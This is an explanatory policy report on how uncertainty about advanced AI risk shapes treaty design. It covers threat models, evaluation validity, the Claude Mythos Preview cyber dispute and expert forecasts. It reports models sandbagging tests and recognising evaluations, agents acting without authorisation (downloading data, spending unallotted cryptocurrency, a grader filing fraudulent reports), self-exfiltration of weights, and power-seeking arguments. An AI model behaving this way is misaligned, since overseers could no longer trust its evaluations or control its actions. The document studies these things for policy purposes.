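# Uncertainty about the risks of advanced AI and what it means for treaty design

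## What a threat model is and what a treaty must settle

A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would set binding limits on how states and the companies under their laws build and use the most capable AI systems. Researchers have drafted several such agreements since 2023. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review these drafts in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and note that many government efforts up to then relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

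Negotiators cannot choose what to limit until they know which dangers they want to prevent. A government that fears terrorists will use AI will want to control who can access powerful models. If the fear is a system that its own developers cannot stop, screening customers does little good, and a treaty has to limit the system's training. A third government may doubt both dangers and suspect that a rival wants limits to keep its lead.

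Specialists call a story of this kind a threat model. It describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and how bad the harm would be. In risk analysis the term usually implies an adversary who means to do damage, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). AI companies use it more loosely. The company safety frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines call for a plausible causal pathway to severe harm, and the dangerous capability may be something a system helps a person do or does on its own. The looser sense suits a treaty better, since some of the harms that worry governments don't involve anyone who means to do damage.

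A threat model in this sense has five parts: an actor (a person, a group, a state or the AI system itself), an AI capability the actor uses, a route from that capability to harm, the defences along the route, and a harm of some size. Other papers divide it differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for instance, uses a hazard, an event and a consequence. However the model is divided, capability alone determines little about the harm. Touzet and colleagues treat capability as a source of risk rather than a risk in itself, because the damage also depends on who uses it and against which target.

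US security agencies express the idea as a formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, in which threat covers the actor and the capability, and vulnerability covers the gaps in the defences. Because the factors are multiplied, reducing any one of them towards zero lowers the risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses polio as an example. Vaccination removed most people's vulnerability, and the risk fell sharply although the virus still exists. The Federation also warns against taking the formula literally, because attackers adapt to defences and so the factors do not stay independent.

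### An attack on a power grid

Suppose a state-backed group uses an AI model to black out part of a power grid. Some groups are interested in this kind of attack. In August the NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to target a make of industrial controller found in American factories, water plants and energy companies.

Evidence on the capability link has changed quickly. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, researchers gave half of their participants AI tools using 2025 models, and the tools mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack from end to end. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran seven models, the latest from February 2026, through simulated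 attacks that included a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Successive generations did better. By October, three of ten models tested by the security company Frenos produced complete plans for attacking industrial systems in about 90% of attempts, as Sabin reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026). However, Frenos had supplied information about the targets, and planning an attack falls short of carrying one out.

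*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, examines two routes to such an attack. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout and then prolong it. The paper identifies no single technical bottleneck on either route.

Operators defend their systems by separating networks, controlling access and installing safety systems that fail safely. Even states often fail to get past these defences, as BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* points out. AI helps both attackers and defenders. It cuts the time, cost and expertise that attackers need to exploit old weaknesses, according to security specialists quoted in Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026). Defenders can use it to find those weaknesses first. Anthropic's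 *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that researchers at a US national laboratory saved a great deal of time by using the company's model Claude to rehearse attacks on a simulated water treatment plant.

The accounts differ on the size of the harm. Iran-backed hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to shut for four days in 2026, with no effect on the country's wider supply. GovAI's scenario is a $100 billion loss, which it estimates would require a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

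Now give this account to two experts, with invented numbers. Both expect five groups to try twice a year each, and both give every attempt a 1% chance of getting through the defences, which makes one successful attack every ten years. The first expert thinks a success would look like the British case and cost $50 million, so the expected damage is $5 million a year. The second thinks the same breach would end in GovAI's $100 billion blackout, and arrives at $10 billion a year. They agree on the actor, the capability, the route and the defences, and their answers differ by a factor of 2,000. (One could object that the operators' skill at restarting the grid is itself a defence. The links do blur at the edges, but the disagreement survives wherever one files it.)

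Real experts disagree in a similar pattern. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each figure in one scenario, an extortion attack on smaller firms, both before and after a discussion. Their estimates varied far more for the quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) than for the chances of success. Part of that difference may arise because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a count of attackers has no such limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements.

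The two experts in the grid example would give their governments very different advice. The first might recommend sturdier substations and no treaty, while the second might accept strict limits on which models anyone may release. Some officials already lean towards resilience measures like sturdier substations. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) describes a US cybersecurity strategy that has moved from prevention towards resilience.

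### The main classes of AI risk

The grid attack is a case of misuse, which is harm that people cause deliberately with the help of an AI system. In loss of control, the actor in the threat model is the AI system itself, which causes harm by acting against human intentions when nobody can correct or stop it. Accidents in critical systems can happen without anyone intending harm. Where AI runs parts of a power network or a financial market, small faults can combine and spread faster than operators can diagnose them. Military or commercial racing is dangerous because rivals who fear falling behind may deploy systems before testing them properly, or leave commanders less time to think in a crisis.

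A city could lose its electricity in any of these ways, and the remedies have little in common. Rules about who may use a powerful model would stop some attackers but do nothing about a faulty AI controller that a utility had bought in good faith. How much weight each class deserves depends on how one expects AI to develop, and people disagree about that.

### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

Negotiators also face different kinds of uncertainty. Decision theorists use "risk" narrowly, for cases where people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as with the roll of a fair die. A utility with decades of records on transformer failures comes close to this. In cases of "ambiguity", people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. For example, zero, one, two or more groups might attack a grid next year, but no record supports a firm probability for each number.

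Ignorance means that some outcomes are missing from the list. The engineers who brought chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators around 1930 did not think of the danger to the ozone layer, which scientists worked out only in the 1970s.

Gaps in knowledge make risk harder to assess for AI than for older hazardous industries. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that this method assumes engineers can say in advance how a system might fail. Nobody can list the possible failures of general-purpose AI in open-ended environments, and the field has no agreed alternative method. Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty to missing knowledge. The historical record is short, outside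 researchers often lack access to the models, and developers fit the systems to data instead of designing them part by part.

Negotiators can put a number on a risk, and under ambiguity they can at least bargain over what the number should be. For a danger that nobody has thought of, they can include general safety margins in the treaty and agree on a procedure for meeting again and changing the text.

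### What the parties have to settle

A treaty can act on any link in a threat model. Cold War hotlines made nuclear powers less likely to misread each other, and New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, limited the size of the arsenals and so the possible consequences of a war. Whichever link the parties choose, they must settle the same five matters, each of which depends on different parts of the threat model.

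| Matter to settle | Links it depends on most | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| The thing the treaty regulates | Actor, capability | The training of models, access to them, or the security of grid equipment |
| The limit | Capability, size of harm | How good at planning attacks a model may be before restrictions apply |
| How to check compliance | Actor, route | Whether inspectors visit data centres, read user records or examine the grid |
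| The response to a breach | Defences, size of harm | How long other states can afford to wait before they act |
| How the rules change or end | All five, but above all capability and defences | What happens once models improve, or operators replace weak controllers |

Most of the drafts that Scholefield and colleagues review regulate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find and count them, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But a compute rule covers only the capability link, not the other four, and compute is a rough measure even of capability. In the Frenos tests, three models that the researchers placed at the frontier constructed attack plans in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, compared with about 90% for the best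 three. Frenos did not name the models, but a compute rule could easily treat all six alike.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes the practice of choosing which risks to track before writing the threat models. States would make the same mistake if they based a treaty on compute because it is easy to count, and only later asked which harms they feared.

The proposed limits range from 10²¹ FLOP, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵ FLOP, from the campaign group PauseAI. These proposals differ by a factor of 10,000, though their proponents all want an agreement. Some drafts set several limits. Tolga Bilge's would reserve development above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each limit reflects a guess about the point at which capability becomes dangerous, and that guess depends on the harm its author has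 in mind.

Compliance checks have to suit the actor who could cause harm and the way they could cause it. If the parties fear enormous training runs, they can learn much of what they need by counting chips. Counting chips will not expose a group that misuses a model already on sale, because the evidence is in the seller's records. Scholefield and colleagues propose auditing both the models and their developers' information security and management, under a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development.

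Whether the parties would give anyone the authority to halt a company's work depends on how much harm they expect and how well they think their defences would hold. After a breach that risks a four-day outage at one plant, states can complain, investigate and ask for compensation. If they fear harm that nobody could reverse, they have to respond before it happens, on evidence of the breach alone. The power to halt work on that evidence is hard to defend under any milder threat model.

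Rules about AI also go out of date quickly. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute limit permits more capable systems each year. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review their limits at least annually, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. Better defences could instead justify raising a limit. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk only until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available. Such a clause works only if the parties have agreed beforehand which mechanisms would count as adequate, and against which threat.

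## Why tests and incidents leave the danger unclear

Even if the parties agreed on which threats to guard against, they would still have to judge whether a given AI system makes one of those threats more likely. The evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do, and from reports of things that went wrong in use. Neither directly shows how dangerous a system is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

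### From a test score to a claim about danger

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of expert virology questions correctly, and a minister concludes that it could help someone build a biological weapon. The minister should first ask whether the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The Federation of American Scientists notes that doing well on the American law-school entrance exam does not show that a model can practise law. In the same way, knowledge of virology is not enough to show that a model can guide a user through harmful laboratory work.

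Many test designers do not establish what their tests measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed papers on 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. About a fifth of the papers did not define what they were measuring, and the reviewers classed 47.8% of the definitions in the rest as contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten consisted of complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Most AI researchers nonetheless report benchmark results as if they were the abilities themselves, according to *Quantifying construct validity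 in large language model evaluations* (2026).

Even with a valid test, a model that does something once may not do it again. Evaluators of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, usually report the average share of tasks completed. Two agents can both score 50% even if one always completes the same half of the tasks and the other completes each task about half the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p* and computing (2*p* − 1)². The first agent gets 1 on every task, because *p* is always 1 or 0, and the second gets 0. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.64.

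This is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues applied to 15 models on two benchmarks. Others measure whether an agent copes with reworded instructions, or whether its stated confidence matches its results. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose but overall reliability barely improved. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety violations out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get an excellent average.

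Bengio and colleagues measure the same gap by task length. In their evidence, which runs to late 2025, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Both lengths have grown since (the length of task that agents could manage had been doubling roughly every seven months), but a gap between them matters however long the tasks are.

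How much an AI agent's unreliability should reassure us depends on the threat model. A power company that lets an unreliable agent run its controls risks an accident. But someone using the same agent to attack the company may need only one success, and can keep trying as long as failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Some of the hacking benchmarks compared in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) allow one attempt at each challenge, while others allow 8, 12 or 16 and count a single success as a pass. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would score about 10% with one attempt and 72% with twelve, if the attempts are independent. Tools and computing power have similar effects. Many recent models do better on hard problems when the user pays for more computation while the model works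 on an answer, so a model's abilities can improve after training ends. Bengio and colleagues point out that this weakens rules based on training compute, the quantity that most draft treaties would limit.

A low score on a test shows only how a model performed with particular prompts, tools and a particular budget. A determined attacker may have a better set-up. Bengio and colleagues accept that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system *can't* do something, which is a problem for governments that want such proof.

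### Models that recognise a test

Testing AI is also difficult in a way that testing a bridge is not, because some models produce different outputs when the prompt looks like a test. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. The written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 included speculation about whether a task was a test and whether to do badly on purpose.

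*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier, trained on the internal signals of each of six models, could tell test prompts from ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore hold information that separates the two situations, but this result does not show whether they act on it.

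The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models state that they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. Yet the same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model because it appeared to recognise the evaluation. Knecht's result is reassuring about models that state they are in a test, but less so about a model that recognises one without mentioning it.

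Hua and colleagues tested a partial remedy. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal signals during the test until it behaved as it did with real users. An inspector would need access to the model's internals to use this method, and developers rarely give outsiders that access. Larger models are also better at recognising tests, so the problem seems likely to get worse.

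### Tests that wear out

Checking whether a test is sound takes time, and models improve in the meantime. For example, the review by Bean and colleagues appeared in November 2025 but covered conference papers only up to 2024. Test questions also end up in training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Most developers do not track or disclose this overlap.

The highest achievable score on a test can also be unclear. On one hacking benchmark, Epoch AI found that about 5% of the challenges had descriptions too vague to solve fairly, so it treated 95% as full marks. On another, the designers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allowed the kind of attack the test demands, so a model that scores 65% might have a perfect result. By the time researchers have worked out what a perfect score is, the best models may have reached it, and researchers can no longer use the test to see which of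 them is stronger.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

An argument in 2026 involved all of these difficulties. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it "demonstrates a leap" in the ability to find weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could secure their software.

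People drew very different conclusions. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox describes views ranging from potential damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars to the claim that small, freely available models could do similar things with the right set-up. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to a charge that he had been too alarmist in an explainer video made days after the announcement. He answered the title's question with "50/50".

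In June the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence and divided Anthropic's claim into two parts, finding flaws in a program and exploiting them. To attack a new flaw, someone must first find it by reading through the program, then turn it into something that makes the program misbehave as they want.

Epoch AI found a real jump in models' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI still judges Mythos Preview to be much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

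Some observers had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They had read their results correctly, but the results were misleading for two reasons. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the organisations in Project Glasswing received a stronger one. Scores on several of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were also near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show.

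*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the Institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The tests therefore gave good evidence of the model's ability to carry out attacks, but little evidence of whether real defences would stop it.

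The evidence is less clear on how well models find flaws. The best models already scored close to the maximum on every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for this ability, so Epoch counted the flaws that organisations reported. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The 262% rise in flaws found could reflect greater spending on the search rather than a leap in the model's ability. The rise means 3.6 times as many flaws were found. If the search effort also grew to 3.6 times its former size, and flaws turn up in proportion to effort, then a model no better than its predecessors would produce the same result. Project Glasswing brought a great deal of new money into the search, and nobody has published figures that would separate the effect of the money from that of the model.

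Other evidence points to a smaller gain. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a very heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Neither case is decisive. Recognising a flaw that somebody else has already located may be much easier than finding it, and other AI tools had already scanned curl, so there may have been little left to find.

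Several users were more impressed. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's as well as this one, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer one is probably better because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves defenders a lot of labour.

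*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that the evidence shows significant advances in finding flaws as well, and urges governments to treat the trend as a national security risk. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Mythos Preview can be excellent at finding flaws without being a large improvement per dollar over earlier models. A government deciding how fast to repair its networks needs to know how good the model is at finding flaws. The case for a treaty limit depends more on whether releasing one more model changes the danger. Judging that requires knowing how much the model improves on earlier ones per dollar, which the evidence leaves open. Finding out would take a trial in which old and new models search the same unexamined code on the same budget.

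### Why incidents don't settle it

Laboratory tests can miss failures. Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, on OpenAI's research blog, that some failures appear only once models are used in the full variety of real situations. Actual incidents might provide the evidence that tests lack.

OpenAI has disclosed an unusual number of incidents. In July 2026 its agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI afterwards set up a public page of similar cases. By mid-October the page listed 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency that its testers had not given it. In a third, a model assigned to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports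 on its findings. In the first two of these cases, the models' written reasoning raised the question of whether the action was ethical or permitted, but the models went ahead.

People disagree about what these incidents are evidence of, though nobody disputes that they happened. Anthropic had similar incidents of its own, and both it and OpenAI put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that left test systems connected to the internet, and on very hard or impossible tasks that drove the models to cheat, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, suspects the training, because an automated grader that fails to notice a successful cheat rewards it and makes the model more likely to cheat again. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, considers a model fundamentally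 misaligned if it gets round its restrictions to finish a task, whatever the practical damage. Many of the specialists cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) focus on the conduct of the two firms rather than on the models.

These readings imply different treaties, or none. Operational mistakes call for better-sealed test environments, which a company can build without a treaty. A fault in how developers reward models would justify rules about training. If capable models tend to work around restrictions in general, sealing the test environment would only delay the problem, and the case for limiting capability itself would be stronger. A download of hospital statistics is compatible with all three readings. Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether earlier, milder misbehaviour foreshadows anything more harmful.

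Later events may not settle which reading is right. OpenAI says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. If incidents now become rarer, that would support the operational reading, but reports would also fall if misbehaviour became harder to see. There is some reason to expect this, because OpenAI found in tests of its model Astra a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour, as Fortune (2026) reported.

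The number of incidents is also a poor guide. Nineteen cases might be many or few, depending on how many runs passed without trouble. Most of them date from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. Outsiders uncovered others. According to Fortune (2026), a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective found traces of agents on a German wiki, then identified more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without authorisation. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had known about the wiki case but had not disclosed it, saying it resembled cases the company had already shared. The count can therefore rise because models behave worse, because people search more, or because the company discloses more.

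### Models that outsiders cannot examine

Kanchwala notes in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the six cases OpenAI disclosed in September all involved unreleased models. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, and that outsiders know little about how the companies use them. There is therefore the least public evidence about the models most relevant to a treaty.

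Most of what the public learns comes from the companies. In remarks quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and that the company had paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger run on hold. An outsider cannot tell from this how serious the problem was or whether two weeks were enough. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Fortune in September that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover events like those on the wiki.

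When a company does not let outsiders evaluate its model, they have as much reason to doubt its warnings as its assurances of safety. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was announcing a powerful model that others could not evaluate, and who suspected hype. A foreign government is in a worse position than that sceptic, because it has to decide whether an American company's warning about its own product is a sincere finding, a sales pitch or an argument for restrictions that would fall on the company's foreign rivals.

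Companies have defensible reasons to withhold information. They want to protect trade secrets, and details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Giving every interested state a copy of a strong hacking model to check the companies' claims would spread the ability the states were worried about.

### What tests can still establish

Tests are still useful, especially for showing that a system *can* do something. Three complete attacks in ten attempts prove that Mythos Preview could take over that simulated network, whatever doubts remain about averages or effort. A government that had thought no AI system could carry out such an attack would have to change its mind.

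Ruling out a danger is harder, but evaluators can do it when the threat depends on a step that the system cannot complete. For example, developers could lose control of a system that copies itself to new computers and keeps running there after they try to shut it down. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to a new server. But the models that evaluators had tested by late 2025 could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks required to rent cloud computing, so they could not spread without human help. A person could remove this obstacle by renting the computers for the system. Evaluators also have to repeat the test for each new generation of models, with enough effort that a failure is good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

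In 2025 several companies tested whether their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would, but the companies could not rule it out, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

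## Why informed people disagree about the danger

Two officials can read the same test results and incident reports and give their governments opposite advice if they start with different ideas of what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists groups these ideas into three views: AI is a mirage, a powerful but normal technology, or the beginning of an autonomous power. Many people hold a mix of these views.

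The views differ most over who can be the actor in a threat model. If AI is a mirage, the only actors are the people who sell it, buy it and believe in it. If it is a normal technology, the actors are people and organisations that work with AI. An AI system is an actor in its own right only in the autonomous-power view, so officials who reject that view will see little reason for a treaty to cover loss of control.

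### Three views of what AI is

People who think advanced AI is a mirage argue that AI companies need investment and choose which demonstrations the public sees, and that people easily mistake a program that writes fluent sentences for a mind. They expect the limits of today's systems to last, and think predictions of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at mental work) mainly keep investors paying. They usually compare today's AI boom to cryptocurrency and to AI's own past, in which bouts of enthusiasm repeatedly ended in disappointment and funding cuts. They worry about fraud, wasted capital and governments buying systems that don't work.

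The claim that AI's abilities are an illusion now looks wrong, at least for mathematics. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Nobody could get such a result by picking a flattering demonstration, and mathematicians can check the proof without trusting the company whose system produced it. The claim that AI is overfunded is separate, since a technology can work and still attract more money than it will ever earn.

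The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the normal-technology view its name. Its best argument is that putting a technology to use can take much longer than inventing it. Electricity raised productivity a great deal, but only once owners had reorganised their factories around it. AI could matter as much and still take decades to spread through hospitals, armies and ministries. The dangers in the meantime come from people trusting unreliable systems too much, some states adopting AI faster than others, and less skilled attackers gaining new abilities.

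New records on capability tests do little to weaken this view, because its supporters already expect capable systems. It would be seriously weakened if organisations handed over whole jobs to AI within a few years without redesigning anything, or if AI systems kept causing harm that no human decision explained. The finding that AI agents' reliability had barely improved over 24 months supports the view but isn't independent of it, because Kapoor was one of the researchers. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 are harder to reconcile with the view, unless careless test set-ups explain them all.

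People who expect AI to become an autonomous power have two main arguments. The first is that AI systems are improving quickly at software engineering, which is a large part of AI research. If this continues, they may automate the work that produces better AI, which would speed up progress. The second is that a system pursuing almost any ambitious aim has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it succeed. Supporters of these arguments compare AI to the evolution of a new kind of intelligence, or to a pandemic, and think comparisons with electricity are misleading.

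The trend argument would weaken if progress stalled despite heavy investment, or if AI took over much of AI research and progress did not accelerate. So far, the pace of progress has supported the argument. In late 2025, the longest software tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time were those that would take a human expert about 25 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert, in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

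The pace of AI progress is weaker evidence for the argument about goals, because a model can prove theorems without any tendency to seek power. The best evidence against such a tendency would be very capable systems that accept shutdown even when it would prevent them from achieving their goal. Evaluators struggle to collect this evidence from models that can tell when they are being tested, because such models may behave differently during tests.

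The Federation of American Scientists points out that much of the dispute comes from people starting with different historical comparisons. New evidence brings two people closer only if they had expected different things. Suppose someone who fears an autonomous power and someone who expects a normal technology both thought it 80% likely that AI would find thousands of software flaws in 2026. When it does, neither has any reason to change their view. People who hold the autonomous-power view add that waiting for direct evidence of the worst outcomes is a mistake, since that evidence may arrive at the same time as the outcomes. Their critics find this unsatisfying because it exempts one theory from the support that other theories need.

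### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tried to find out whether such disagreements shrink when people argue them through. Between June and October 2022, it brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics over the following year or two. The tournament offered rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

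| Year | Who answered | Outcome by 2100 | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts | AI catastrophe | 12% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI catastrophe | 2.13% |
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| 2023 | Concerned group | Extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI | 25% at the start, 20% at the end |
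| 2023 | Sceptical group | Extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI | 0.10% at the start, 0.12% at the end |
| 2026 | AI experts, if progress to 2030 is slow | AI catastrophe | 2% |
| 2026 | AI experts, if progress to 2030 is rapid | AI catastrophe | 10% |

(A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's people die within five years.)

Four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did little to change participants' views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for confirmation of what they already think when no result could embarrass them for decades. It reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. This pattern fits the paper's explanation, but it would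 also fit a sincere belief that the danger will arrive late.

Short-term accuracy hasn't shown which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, and that both had underestimated AI progress. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

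### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never fully understood the argument for concern. The Institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the medians for these 22 people don't represent opinion across the field.

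The participants read background material and debated on a forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. At the end, the two groups' median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to OpenAI's newly released GPT-4, so the debate itself moved people even less than the medians show.

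*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, rules out two simple explanations: that the sceptics and the concerned group misunderstood each other, and that the sceptics doubted powerful AI was coming. Each group could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. The median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group.

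The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, but this accounted for only part of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the groups' median estimates were still 32% and 1%.

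Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar estimates of the chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Such outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. A treaty negotiated this decade has to address the nearer-term risks, on which the groups differed most.

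These answers reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the precedent of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

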